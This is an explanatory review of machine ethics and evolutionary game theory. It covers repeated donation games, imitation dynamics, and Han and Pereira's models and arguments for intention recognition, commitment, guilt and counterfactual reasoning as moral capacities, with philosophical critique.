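# Moral Capacities and Social Agency in Machine Ethics: Intention Recognition, Commitment, Guilt and Counterfactual Reasoning

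## What problem do these models address, and how do they work?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave morally, and the use of computational models to study morality itself. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) adopt a definition that focuses on how a machine's behaviour affects its users and the other machines it interacts with. They report that some researchers are motivated by the fear that increasingly autonomous machines will do harm unless their builders give them some ethics, and others by the hope that ethical theory will improve when someone has to state it precisely enough for a computer.

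The field has two lines of work that are rarely combined. One concerns moral judgement in a single agent. A programmer gives the agent facts, rules and preferences, usually in a logic programming language, and the agent derives from them whether an act is permissible. The other concerns how moral behaviour spreads in a population. The modeller fills a population with agents that follow different rules, lets them interact repeatedly, and records which rules become common, without telling the agents what is right. The computer scientists The Anh Han and Luís Moniz Pereira have worked on both. In *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, they distinguish an individual and a collective "realm". In the collective realm, they ask whether abilities such as recognising intentions, making commitments or feeling guilt make cooperation more common.

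The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues shows how far apart the two lines of research are. It covers 49 papers describing 48 machines that implement an ethical theory. Its selection rules exclude simulations in which researchers watch ethics emerge among artificial agents, so it leaves out the population models. That is reasonable given the survey's purpose, since a population model does not produce a machine that anyone could deploy. It shows which rules of behaviour survive alongside others, and a designer still has to decide what to build based on that finding.

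Survival also doesn't make a strategy morally right. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021), in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, accept that a society's consensus is no reliable guide to what is right, and treat ethics as something that grew out of the cognitive capacities of a social species. On that view, it makes sense to study moral problems as contests between strategies. Someone who rejects the view can still use the results, but only as findings about cooperation, which is what the models measure.

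### The donation game

In these models, an agent cooperates when it accepts a loss so that another agent benefits. Game theorists have long used the prisoner's dilemma to show why this is difficult. In Han and Pereira's version, two prisoners each get six years if both stay silent and eight if both confess. If only one confesses, that one gets two years and the other gets ten. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does (two years instead of six, or eight instead of ten), so both confess and serve eight years when they could have served six.

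The donation game has the same structure with simpler numbers. Two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. A defector pays and gives nothing. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 0 |

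*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) uses these same four payoffs in a model of commitment. In either column, defection yields 1 more than cooperation, because the defector avoids the cost of cooperating and what a player receives depends only on the other's choice. In a single round, a player who cares only about the payoff therefore defects, without needing to guess what the partner will do. Two such players get 0 each, although both would have got 1 by cooperating.

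The same thing happens in a larger group. Suppose 100 agents, half of them cooperators, all play each other once. A cooperator meets 49 other cooperators and 50 defectors and averages about −0.01 per game. A defector meets 50 cooperators and 49 other defectors and averages about 1.01. If agents copy whoever does well, cooperators disappear and the population's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. Engineers face this problem too. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that autonomous agents that respond to individual rewards have little incentive to cooperate as a group.

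### Repeated play and mistakes

Repetition changes the calculation because a player can respond to what the partner did in earlier rounds. Models usually fix a probability ω that the same pair plays another round. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − ω), so ω = 0.9 gives an average of ten rounds (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015, *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*).

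Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, an agent that always defects gets 2 in the first round and nothing after that, while an agent that always cooperates gets 1 every round, for a total of 10. More generally, always cooperating beats always defecting against tit-for-tat when (b − c)/(1 − ω) is greater than b. With b = 2 and c = 1, ω must be above one half, which means more than two rounds on average. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the best reply to a partner who always defects is still to defect.

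A repeated game allows infinitely many strategies, since a player's move could depend on every earlier round. To keep the number manageable, many modellers consider only "memory-one" strategies, which depend only on the previous round. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, write each of these as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. For the four standard strategies, every probability is either 0 or 1, so a table can list the next move.

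| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the player cooperated | Only the partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its previous move after a payoff of 1 or 2 (a win) and changes it after a payoff of 0 or −1 (a loss).

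Tit-for-tat became famous through two tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. It won both, and according to the review in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod attributed this to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it resumes cooperation when the opponent does, and opponents can easily see what it is doing.

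Tit-for-tat has a serious weakness when players make mistakes. Modellers represent mistakes as noise, a small probability α that an agent does the opposite of what it intended. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the victim retaliates in the next round, while the other player copies the victim's earlier cooperation. They then take turns exploiting each other, getting 2 and −1 alternately, an average of 0.5 instead of 1. Only another mistake can end the alternation, and it may just as well leave both defecting as restore cooperation. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, call these episodes vendettas. In an endless game, even a very low error rate eventually brings two tit-for-tat players down to half the payoff of mutual cooperation. Shorter games suffer less, but errors are not rare in them.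 Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one of the 20 moves goes wrong is 18 per cent with α = 0.01 and 88 per cent with α = 0.1.

One remedy is generous tit-for-tat, in which a player sometimes forgives a defection by cooperating. Baek and colleagues give the standard probability of forgiving as 1 − c/b, which is one half when b = 2 and c = 1.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from mistakes differently. After an accidental defection, the offender has just received 2 and so defects again, while the victim has received −1 and switches to defection. Both now get 0, which they count as a loss, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, the paper that made the strategy well known, reports that it also has the advantage of exploiting unconditional cooperators. If it defects by accident against one of them, it gets 2 and keeps defecting. This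 stops unconditional cooperators from spreading through the population and making it easier for defectors to invade.

Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to an agent that always defects. It cooperates with the defector every second round, so the defector gets b and 0 alternately and averages b/2 per round. Two win-stay, lose-shift players each get b − c per round. Baek and colleagues calculate that the defector therefore does better when c is more than half of b. At b = 2 and c = 1 the two payoffs are equal, so any higher cost would favour the defector.

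### How strategies spread in a population

Two strategies are easy enough to compare by hand, but in a population with five or twenty, the success of each depends on how common all the others are. Evolutionary game theory was made for this situation. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, traces the theory to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price formalised contests between animals. In the models of moral capacities, the evolution is cultural, meaning that agents copy each other rather than breed.

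A typical model has a fixed population of, say, N = 100 agents, each with one strategy. Every agent plays the others, and its average or total payoff serves as its fitness, the measure by which potential imitators judge its success. An agent follows its strategy throughout a game and can change it only afterwards.

The change comes through a copying rule. The simulation draws two agents at random, a learner and a role model, and compares their payoffs. In the form that *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) sets out, the learner takes over the role model's strategy with probability

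1 / (1 + exp(−β × (role model's payoff − learner's payoff))).

The number β measures how strongly payoffs influence the decision. At β = 0 they have no influence, and the learner copies with probability 0.5. If the role model's payoff is higher by 1, the learner copies with probability 0.73 at β = 1, but only 0.52 at β = 0.1. If it is lower by 1, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.48, so agents sometimes copy a worse strategy, as people with imperfect information do. With a very large β, the learner nearly always ends up with the better strategy. In physics, this curve is called the Fermi function. The method is still in common use, for example in *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026).

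The probability of copying depends on the product of β and the payoff difference, so the same β can have different effects across models. For example, β = 0.1 has a weak effect when agents compare payoffs from a single round and a much stronger one when they compare totals. In the ten-round example above, the steady cooperator was ahead of the steady defector by 8, which raises the probability of copying to 0.69 at β = 0.1.

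If agents only copied each other, one strategy would eventually take over, by luck or merit, and the process would stop. Modellers therefore add mutation, so that with a small probability an agent adopts a strategy at random. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so the population never contains more than two strategies at once, the resident and the mutant. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over with probability 1/N, or 1 in 100 here, which is the benchmark for other mutants' chances.

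Always cooperate and always defect can serve as an example, played in single rounds with b = 2 and c = 1. N is 100 and β is 0.1, the values that Han and colleagues use. A defector's average payoff is higher than a cooperator's by c + b/(N − 1), about 1.02, whatever the mix of strategies. Under the copying rule, one defector among 99 cooperators takes over with a probability of about 0.097, nearly ten times the benchmark. One cooperator among 99 defectors takes over about once in 250,000 attempts. The bias in each act of copying is small (0.52 or 0.53 instead of 0.5), but its effect compounds because a mutant needs many successful steps to take over the population. Game theorists call defection "risk-dominant" over cooperation here, meaning that a defector is more likely to take over a population of cooperators than the other way round.

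The modeller uses the takeover probabilities for every pair of strategies to calculate the share of time the population spends in each uniform state over the very long run. In the example, the whole population defects for more than 99.99 per cent of that time. Most results in the field take the form of this list of time shares, called the stationary distribution. The calculation assumes that mutations are extremely rare, but *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) notes that the approximation also holds at somewhat higher rates.

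### Reading the results

A reported frequency of 60 per cent for a strategy usually means that the population spends 60 per cent of the time with every agent using that strategy, not that 60 agents in 100 use it at any one moment.

In one run by Baek and colleagues, the available strategies are always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and the reverse of tit-for-tat, and players occasionally make mistakes. (The updating rule is slightly different, in that one random agent dies at each step and fitter agents are more likely to supply the replacement, but the shares mean the same thing.) Always defect gets a share of 61.9 per cent, yet a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, a little above the benchmark of 0.01. Unconditional cooperators then displace tit-for-tat, because they do not get caught in repeated retaliation, and defectors displace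 the unconditional cooperators. The population cycles through these stages, and defection has the largest share because its stage lasts longest.

A strategy's share should also be compared with what chance would give it, which is 25 per cent when there are four strategies. Baek and colleagues admit all sixteen memory-one strategies that do not randomise, so chance would give each about 6 per cent. When the cost of cooperation is low, win-stay, lose-shift gets 26.0 per cent and always defect gets 10.9. Win-stay, lose-shift is then the most successful strategy by a wide margin, although the population still spends nearly three quarters of its time playing others. In their example where the cost exceeds half the benefit, always defect gets 26.6 per cent and win-stay, lose-shift gets 7.8.

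The shares depend on which strategies the modeller includes, so a finding that some capacity "promotes cooperation" means that it does so in competition with those particular strategies. Most models also assume that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any strategy. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced this assumption with other reasonable ones in two classic models, one of reciprocity and one of punishment, and got less cooperation in both. I would therefore trust the direction of an effect more than its size, though I don't think the published percentages are worthless.

 

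### Groups and coordination

The public goods game is the standard model for dilemmas with more than two parties. Each member of a group can pay into a common pot. The game multiplies the total by a fixed factor and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. With five players, a contribution of 1 and a factor of 3, everyone gains 2 if all contribute. If one player free-rides, that player gains 2.4 and the other four gain 1.4 each. Each unit paid in returns only 0.6 to the payer, so the temptation to defect is the same as in the donation game, but retaliating against one defector now also hurts the cooperators in the group.

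In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter, a hare 1, and hunting stag alone nothing, each does best by hunting whatever the partner hunts. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither gains by betraying a cooperative partner, but doubt about each other can keep them from the better outcome. *Learning with repeated-game strategies* simulated learning agents in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents most often settled on "grim trigger", which cooperates until the partner first defects and then never again. In the stag hunt, win-stay, lose-shift was also among the most frequent strategies.

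## Why would acting morally in a group require these capacities?

Pereira, Han and their co-authors study intention recognition, commitment, guilt and reasoning about what might have happened because they think moral behaviour in a group depends on these abilities, which they call moral capacities. Pereira and Lopes explain the reasons for this view most fully in *Machine Ethics* (2020), a short book for general readers. Han and Pereira add the philosophy of mind, and Pereira and colleagues draw the conclusion in their 2021 survey. The following argument combines these texts, none of which numbers its premises.

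1. Morality exists to make life in groups work.
2. Life in groups poses particular problems, such as free-riding.
3. Each capacity solves one of these problems, and agents that lack the capacity cannot solve it.
4. A capacity consists in what it does, whatever its owner is made of.
5. Therefore any agent, human or machine, needs these capacities to act morally in a group.

The argument depends on the second half of premise 3. If guilt were only one of several ways to solve a problem, an agent could do without it and the conclusion would not follow. Pereira and colleagues accept the stronger claim when they write that the capacities "are necessary in order to identify false commitments and free-riders", among other tasks.

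### Morality as a group matter

Pereira and Lopes support the first premise by arguing that someone alone on an island has no need of morality, but a population does because its members have to cooperate and behave in ways that benefit everyone. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, an article that summarises the book, Pereira (2020) adds that evolution favoured the capacities behind morality because they helped our ancestors live together. He calls this thesis "relatively non-controversial".

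Some anthropologists hold a similar view, called "morality as cooperation". *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, an online essay exploring the theory as a basis for aligning AI, describes it as the claim that moral systems evolved by natural selection to help social groups survive and succeed. The best-known evidence comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), in which Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and dividing resources fairly. Almost all the moral judgements they found about such behaviour were favourable. This is good evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation, but the first premise goes further by ruling out duties unrelated to group life. Kant, for instance, thought that people have duties to themselves, which would apply to the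 islander too.

The second premise is easier to accept. Pereira and Lopes say the essential problem of cooperation is to make it possible while controlling those who want to abuse it. They add that exploiters disguise themselves, and that humans have gone through a kind of arms race between deceiving and detecting deception, which probably explains part of the growth of the human brain. In the previous section's games, cooperators can also defect by accident, and two hunters who would both prefer the stag may not trust each other to hunt it.

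### A capacity for each problem

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank imagines a talented cook and a shrewd manager who could do well by opening a restaurant together. Each could cheat without the other finding out, the cook by taking kickbacks from suppliers and the manager by falsifying the accounts. Frank uses the example to explain guilt, but it can be extended to all four capacities and helps to distinguish the problems they address.

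| Problem | Capacity | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Telling partners from exploiters | Intention recognition | The cook infers from the manager's past dealings whether he means to cheat. |
| Securing future conduct | Commitment | They sign a contract under which a cheat owes compensation. |
| Correcting one's own wrongs | Guilt | The manager cheats, feels bad, owns up and repays the money. |
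| Learning from what was not done | Counterfactual reasoning | The cook works out how the year would have gone with an outside accountant. |

Han and Pereira treat intention recognition as the "foundational cornerstone" on which the other capacities build. An agent that can infer what others intend can choose its partners and avoid spending resources on agreements with free-riders. It can also distinguish an accident from a betrayal, which tit-for-tat cannot. Pereira and colleagues add that people care about the thinking behind an act as well as the act itself. People tend to trust someone who cooperates without considering defection more than someone who considers it and decides against it.

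Recognising an intention is of limited use if the other person can change their mind. A commitment addresses this by settling future conduct. In the models, it is an agreement made before acting, and whoever breaks it usually owes compensation. Pereira and colleagues describe commitment as the reverse side of intention recognition, because an agent that offers to commit shows what it intends.

Philosophers have used "commitment" for something more demanding. In *Walking Together* (1990), Margaret Gilbert argues that two people out on a walk together are jointly committed, unlike two people who happen to be walking side by side. If one of them strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to object, and neither can call off the walk alone, although each could call off a private plan. A joint commitment needs no penalty for breaking it, whereas an agent in the models can always defect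 and accept the penalty. Gilbert also separates the obligations of joint commitment from moral ones. For example, two burglars who agree to rob a house owe it to each other to turn up, even though morally neither should go.

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies children and great apes, argues in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) that joint commitment arose when early humans came to depend on finding food together, some 400,000 years ago. They formed joint intentions, in which both partners pursued one goal and each knew what the other's role required. They then committed to seeing the task through, and each accepted that their partner could protest if they slackened. In his account, guilt is the same protest directed at oneself. Later, in larger cultural groups, humans extended this commitment from their partners to the norms of the whole group.

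Tomasello supports the history with experiments on children. In one, reported in *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, 2009), researchers tempted 60 children aged three and four away while they were playing beside an adult. Children who had agreed beforehand to play with the adult were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing over a toy. The result shows that children grasp joint commitment early, but it cannot show when our ancestors began to or whether morality grew out of it.

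### Guilt and credible promises

Frank explains guilt with the example of a cook and a manager who could run a profitable restaurant together, but neither can catch the other cheating. A contract is little help because nobody could enforce it. But a manager who would feel terrible about stealing will be honest even when stealing is safe. If the cook can see this, he will want that manager as a partner, so the manager's capacity for guilt earns him a share in the restaurant even though it makes him pass up some chances to steal.

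In Frank's numerical example, two honest partners earn 4 each and two cheats earn 2 each, while a cheat with an honest partner earns 6 and leaves the partner with nothing. If honest people can recognise each other at no cost, they pair up and earn 4 each, which leaves the cheats to pair with each other and earn 2 each. If cheats can imitate the signs of honesty perfectly, people pair up at random. A cheat then earns 2 more on average than an honest person, so honesty dies out.

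The realistic case lies between these two. Suppose an honest person can inspect a potential partner at a cost of 1, which guarantees a payoff of 3. Not inspecting yields, on average, 4 times the share of honest people in the population, which is more than 3 only when that share is above three quarters. Honest people therefore stop inspecting when the share is above this level, which lets cheats do well, and inspect when it is below, which makes cheats do badly. The population settles at 75 per cent honest people and 25 per cent cheats.

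The calculation depends on whether others can tell that a person is disposed to feel guilt, for instance from a blush or a tone of voice. If nobody could detect this disposition in the manager, it would still keep him honest, but it would not get him the partnership.

Pereira and Lopes adopt from Frank and the biologist Robert Trivers the central idea that guilt makes defection emotionally unpleasant and therefore less attractive. In their account, the prospect of guilt deters wrongdoing, and guilt drives an agent that has already done wrong to confess, apologise or make amends to get rid of the feeling. They distinguish guilt from shame, which depends on being caught and on having a reputation to lose. Guilt can work when nobody is watching, as in the restaurant.

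Guilt depends on the ability to recognise intentions. Pereira and colleagues argue that guilt about harming someone only makes sense if that person did not also intend harm, and give the example of a soldier who kills to avoid being killed. They built this condition into their models, where agents can have social guilt, which they act on only towards partners who are also prone to guilt.

### Could have done otherwise

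Counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different, has two roles in the argument. One is to help agents learn. Instead of only copying others, an agent can ask how it would have done with a different choice, and so discover a better strategy before anyone else has tried it. Pereira and Lopes point out that selfish agents can do this too, so the ability doesn't make anyone moral by itself.

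The other role concerns responsibility. Drawing on the legal philosopher Michael Moore, Pereira and colleagues describe a test that compares the world after an action with the world as it would have been without it. If the restaurant would have failed even with honest accounts, the manager still stole, but he did not cause the failure.

Pereira and Lopes add that an act is moral only if the agent could have refrained from it. They write that if every situation allowed only one response, it would make no sense to talk about morals. This is a version of an old idea that Harry Frankfurt named the principle of alternate possibilities: people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise.

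Frankfurt named the principle and argued against it in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He imagines a man, Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act and will force him to do it if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never has to act. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems fully responsible for it. Philosophers still disagree about whether such cases refute the principle. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge a related complication, which is that people often feel guilty about harm they could not have prevented.

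The principle also leaves a gap in the argument because it concerns the options an agent has, whereas counterfactual reasoning is the ability to think about options. A sleepwalker may have several ways through a room without considering any of them. Jeffrey White (2020), in *Pereira book review*, uses deliberation to connect having options with thinking about them. On his reading of the book, a moral agent must have options and exercises its freedom by comparing them and choosing the one with the best consequences, so moral agency "depends on counterfactual reasoning".

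White also raises the difficulty that Pereira and Lopes believe each cause has only one physically possible consequence, which seems to leave an agent no alternatives. They reply that free will probably emerges from the interaction of the elements in a situation, and that autonomy depends on whether the agent can generate and analyse possible futures. If they are right, having options in the morally relevant sense is largely a matter of being able to represent them. That would resolve the difficulty, but only for readers who accept this view of free will.

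### How the list of capacities grew

The list of capacities grew over several papers and was not derived from a complete list of the problems of group life. *Software sans Emotions but with Ethical Discernment* (Pereira, 2016) credits five abilities with promoting cooperation in the models: intention recognition, commitment, revenge, apology and forgiveness. It leaves guilt for future work. Han and Pereira's 2019 chapter adds guilt, and the 2021 survey adds counterfactual reasoning. All three lists include revenge, but the survey's concluding sentence about what is necessary omits it.

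Han and Pereira also give a different list for moral judgement in a single agent. Its "ingredients that are essential to moral agency" include preferences, argumentation, rules that the agent must not violate, and abduction (inferring an explanation for what one observes). Counterfactual reasoning is the only ability on both this list and the survey's list for groups, so there is more reason to count it as part of moral agency in general than there is for the others.

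White notes that the book contains surprisingly little about the computer models and takes their results as given. The evidence for the third premise therefore has to come from the technical papers on each capacity.

### Function and material

The fourth premise extends the argument to machines, since the first three could be true of human beings without implying anything about machines. It comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Han and Pereira trace this view to Alan Turing's work on computation. The same program can run on physically different computers, and the hardware doesn't matter as long as the result is the same. They apply this to minds, concluding that physically different beings can be in the same mental state and cooperate on that basis.

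Guilt is the hardest case, because people think of it as something they feel in their bodies. Pereira's 2016 chapter treats emotions in software as heuristics, or rules of thumb, that affect what an agent does. Pereira and Lopes argue that emotions help an organism anticipate events and prepare a response. They borrow the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's idea that memories carry an emotional mark, which lets people decide when they have no time to weigh the pros and cons. A machine could do the same without hormones. Pereira and Lopes give the example of Gasparzinho, a robot that a Lisbon team developed for children in hospital with cancer. It can recognise the children's emotions to some extent and respond to them, although it has no emotions like theirs.

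Pereira and Lopes do not apply the idea consistently. In the same chapter, they write that simulated courage never has the same results as real courage. A functionalist can agree only if "simulated" means imitating the outward signs of courage without the disposition to act bravely.

Han and Pereira also use functionalism to draw conclusions about humans from simple programs. If guilt is a matter of function, then we can learn something about human guilt by studying a population of such programs.

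### Three readings of "necessary"

The conclusion that an agent "needs" the capacities can mean three different things. Guilt shows the difference most clearly.

- **Conceptual:** a being that cannot feel guilt does not count as a moral agent, that is, as a being whom others can hold responsible for right and wrong acts, however well it behaves.
- **Functional:** agents that cannot feel guilt are unable to behave well in groups.
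- **Evolutionary:** morality could not have arisen among creatures that were unable to feel guilt.

A delivery robot might feel no guilt in any sense, and keep all its promises because its engineers gave it a fixed rule to do so. If it got on well in every group it joined, it would be a counterexample to the functional reading. Someone who holds the conceptual reading could reply that the robot is reliable but not moral. The example would not refute the evolutionary reading either, because that reading is about our ancestors, who had no engineers to give them fixed rules.

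The authors in this section need different readings, and some of them need no strict necessity at all.

| Author | What the author claims | Reading the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | Acting together consists in being jointly committed. | Conceptual, but about joint action and not about morality |
| Tomasello | Human morality grew out of joint intentions and commitments. | Evolutionary |
| Frank | Guilt makes promises credible and so pays for itself. | None: guilt only has to be an advantage |
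| White | Moral agency depends on counterfactual reasoning. | Conceptual |
| Han and Pereira | The capacities make cooperation more common than it is without them. | None for this claim; functional if machines must have them |

The survey is harder to classify. Pereira and colleagues write that the capacities are necessary "in order to" identify free-riders and perform other tasks, which is the functional reading. In the same sentence, they claim to have justified the capacities' "fundamental status" in theories of social agency, the ability to act with and towards others whose choices affect one's own results. A reader could take this as a conceptual claim. However, their evidence consists of comparisons between populations with and without a capacity, which are relevant to the functional reading, and to the evolutionary one if the simulated population resembles early human groups closely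 enough.

Pereira and Lopes use all three readings. Their remark that morality makes no sense without alternatives is conceptual. Their claim that moral behaviour in a population requires certain cognitive capacities is functional, and they introduce it with "We assume". Their account of guilt starts as an evolutionary one. They describe a model in which agents prone to guilt spread through a population, and conclude from it "that machines must feel guilt". That conclusion depends on the functional reading, because even if humans could only have become moral through guilt, an engineer might be able to build a machine that keeps its promises without it.

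## How can an agent recognise intentions, and does this help a group cooperate?

Han and Pereira treat intention recognition as the foundation of the other capacities, so it is a natural starting point for testing whether agents need them. AI researchers had studied intention recognition for decades, but mostly with small numbers of agents. In *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, Han, Pereira and Santos (2011) gave the ability to agents in an evolving population and tested whether it would spread. Their agent judges whether its partner is cooperative on the whole. In a second model from the same year, the agent works out which strategy its partner is playing and chooses the most profitable reply. Both agents do well, but they respond in opposite ways to a partner who always cooperates.

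### From trust to intention to moves

The first model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has probabilities that depend on its causes. In this network, the partner's trust in the recogniser influences the partner's intention, which influences the partner's moves. The recogniser sees only the moves and infers the intention from them. "Intention" here means the partner's general character towards the recogniser, either cooperative or defecting, rather than a plan for the next move.

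The recogniser remembers its last M rounds with each partner and keeps two scores. P is the number of times the recogniser cooperated minus the number of times it defected, and Q is the same difference for the partner. The model turns these scores into probabilities as follows.

- **Trust:** the partner trusts the recogniser with probability 1/2 + P/(2M). This is 1 if the recogniser cooperated in every remembered round, 0 if it always defected, and one half before the first round.
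- **Intention:** a partner who trusts the recogniser has a cooperative intention with probability h, and a partner who does not has one with probability 1 − h. The number h, which is at least 0.5, measures the recogniser's optimism.
- **Moves:** the partner's record has probability 1/2 + Q/(2M) if the intention is cooperative and 1/2 − Q/(2M) if it is not.

The first two assumptions give the probability x that the partner is cooperative before the recogniser considers the partner's moves. It is h times the probability of trust plus (1 − h) times the probability of distrust, which simplifies to x = 1/2 + sP/(2M), where s = 2h − 1. Let m stand for 1/2 + Q/(2M). By Bayes' rule, a cooperative intention is at least as likely as a defecting one when xm ≥ (1 − x)(1 − m). Multiplying out the right-hand side reduces this to x + m ≥ 1, so the recogniser cooperates if

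sP + Q ≥ 0.

Suppose that h = 0.6, so that s = 0.2, and that the recogniser remembers two rounds.

| Recogniser's last two moves | Partner's last two moves | 0.2P + Q | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated twice | Cooperated twice | 2.4 | cooperate |
| Cooperated twice | Defected once | 0.4 | cooperate |
| Cooperated twice | Defected twice | −1.6 | defect |
| Defected once | Defected once | 0 | cooperate |
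| Defected twice | Defected once | −0.4 | defect |

A recogniser that has been cooperating therefore tolerates one defection but not two. If one of two recognisers defects by accident, both cooperate from the next round on. After the same accident, two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating against each other in turn, and two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect for one round before cooperating again.

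The last row of the table shows what the recogniser gains by considering its own moves. If a player who always defects cooperates once by mistake, tit-for-tat responds by cooperating. The recogniser has been defecting too, so it assumes that the partner has no reason to trust it and continues to defect. With a memory of two rounds, the recogniser's own record matters only when the partner cooperated in one round and defected in the other, and any h strictly between 0.5 and 1 produces the same decisions.

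The rule changes Q by the same amount whether a defection is deliberate or accidental, although telling the two apart was one of the promised advantages of recognising intentions. A partner who alternates between cooperation and defection always has one of each in the recogniser's memory, so the recogniser keeps cooperating. With b = 2 and c = 1, the alternating player averages 1.5 per round and the recogniser 0, while two recognisers get 1 each. Alternating players could therefore invade a population of recognisers. Tit-for-two-tats, an older strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row, has the same weakness. The alternating strategy is one of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, but Han and colleagues did not include it among the competitors.

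### Competition in noise

Han and colleagues calculated the results for separate populations of 100 agents. The strategies in each population were always cooperate, always defect and one other. The games lasted ten rounds on average, and recognisers remembered two rounds. The table gives the share of time that all agents in a population used the third strategy.

| Third strategy | b/c = 2, β = 0.1, 1% noise | b/c = 3, β = 1, 10% noise |
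|---|---|---|
| Intention recogniser | 68% | 91% |
| Tit-for-tat | 54% | 10% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 4% | 0% |

By chance, each strategy would account for a third of the time. Always defect accounted for most of the remaining time, with 25 per cent in the first recogniser population and 95 per cent in the first population with win-stay, lose-shift. The recogniser's lead over tit-for-tat is modest when mistakes are rare and agents respond weakly to payoffs, but very large when mistakes are common and agents nearly always copy the more successful strategy.

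The advantage comes entirely from handling mistakes. Han and colleagues note that without noise the recogniser behaves like tit-for-tat against these opponents. They show that when error rates are small and games are long enough, recognisers earn more from each other than tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift players earn from their own kind. Recognisers also lose less to players who always defect, but they earn the least of the three from unconditional cooperators because they are the least likely to retaliate for an accident.

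Win-stay, lose-shift does badly because it is vulnerable to defectors, and it does better once tit-for-tat has eliminated them. When Han and colleagues put all five strategies into one population, with b/c = 3, win-stay, lose-shift performed well, but recognisers still dominated the population most of the time.

Comparing the recogniser with generous tit-for-tat would have been more informative, because that strategy also forgives mistakes but infers nothing about its partner. Han and colleagues discuss it in their introduction but leave it out of these comparisons. The results therefore show that the recogniser copes with mistakes better than two strategies known to have trouble with mistakes or with defectors, but we can't tell from them how much of its success depends on inference and how much on forgiveness.

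### Longer memory and optimism

Recognisers misjudge other players less often when they remember more rounds. Han and colleagues simulated memories of two, six and ten rounds, with noise of up to about 14 per cent. As memory grew, recognisers defected less often against each other and against unconditional cooperators, and cooperated less often with players who always defect.

A long memory also makes a recogniser slow to respond when its partner's behaviour changes. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, a recogniser with a memory of ten and h = 0.6 has P = 10 and Q = 10. If the partner then starts to defect, each defection lowers Q by 2, and the recogniser stops cooperating only after the seventh. A partner could therefore build up trust and then exploit it. None of the competing strategies does this, so the simulations show the benefits of a long memory but not this drawback.

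Optimism has similar effects. Han and colleagues show that a higher h makes the recogniser more patient with a partner who has been cooperative, but slower to forgive one after a run of mutual defection. An accident in the first few rounds can then create a bad impression that takes a long time to correct. They suggest that h should start low and rise as the number of rounds increases.

All this requires a history with the same partner. In a single encounter, an agent must rely on something else, such as an agreement or the partner's reputation. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) models observers who judge whether someone is good by taking into account how often people make mistakes, how often observers misperceive them, and how common good people are. The rule sP + Q ≥ 0 contains none of these quantities, so it gives a defection the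 same weight whether accidents happen once in a hundred moves or once in ten.

### Identifying the partner's strategy

Han, Pereira and Santos present the second model in *The Role of Intention Recognition in The Evolution of Cooperative Behavior*. In this model, an intention is a complete strategy. The agent learns to recognise four strategies from a corpus of recorded games: always cooperate; always defect; tit-for-tat; and win-stay, lose-shift.

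To build the corpus, Han and colleagues played every possible sequence of moves against each strategy 20 times, in games of five to ten rounds with 5 per cent noise. A ten-round game has 1,024 such sequences. Each entry records the outcome of the previous round and the strategy's next move, such as mutual cooperation followed by cooperation. When the agent meets a partner, it looks up how often each known strategy made the moves it has just seen, multiplies these frequencies, and chooses the strategy with the highest result.

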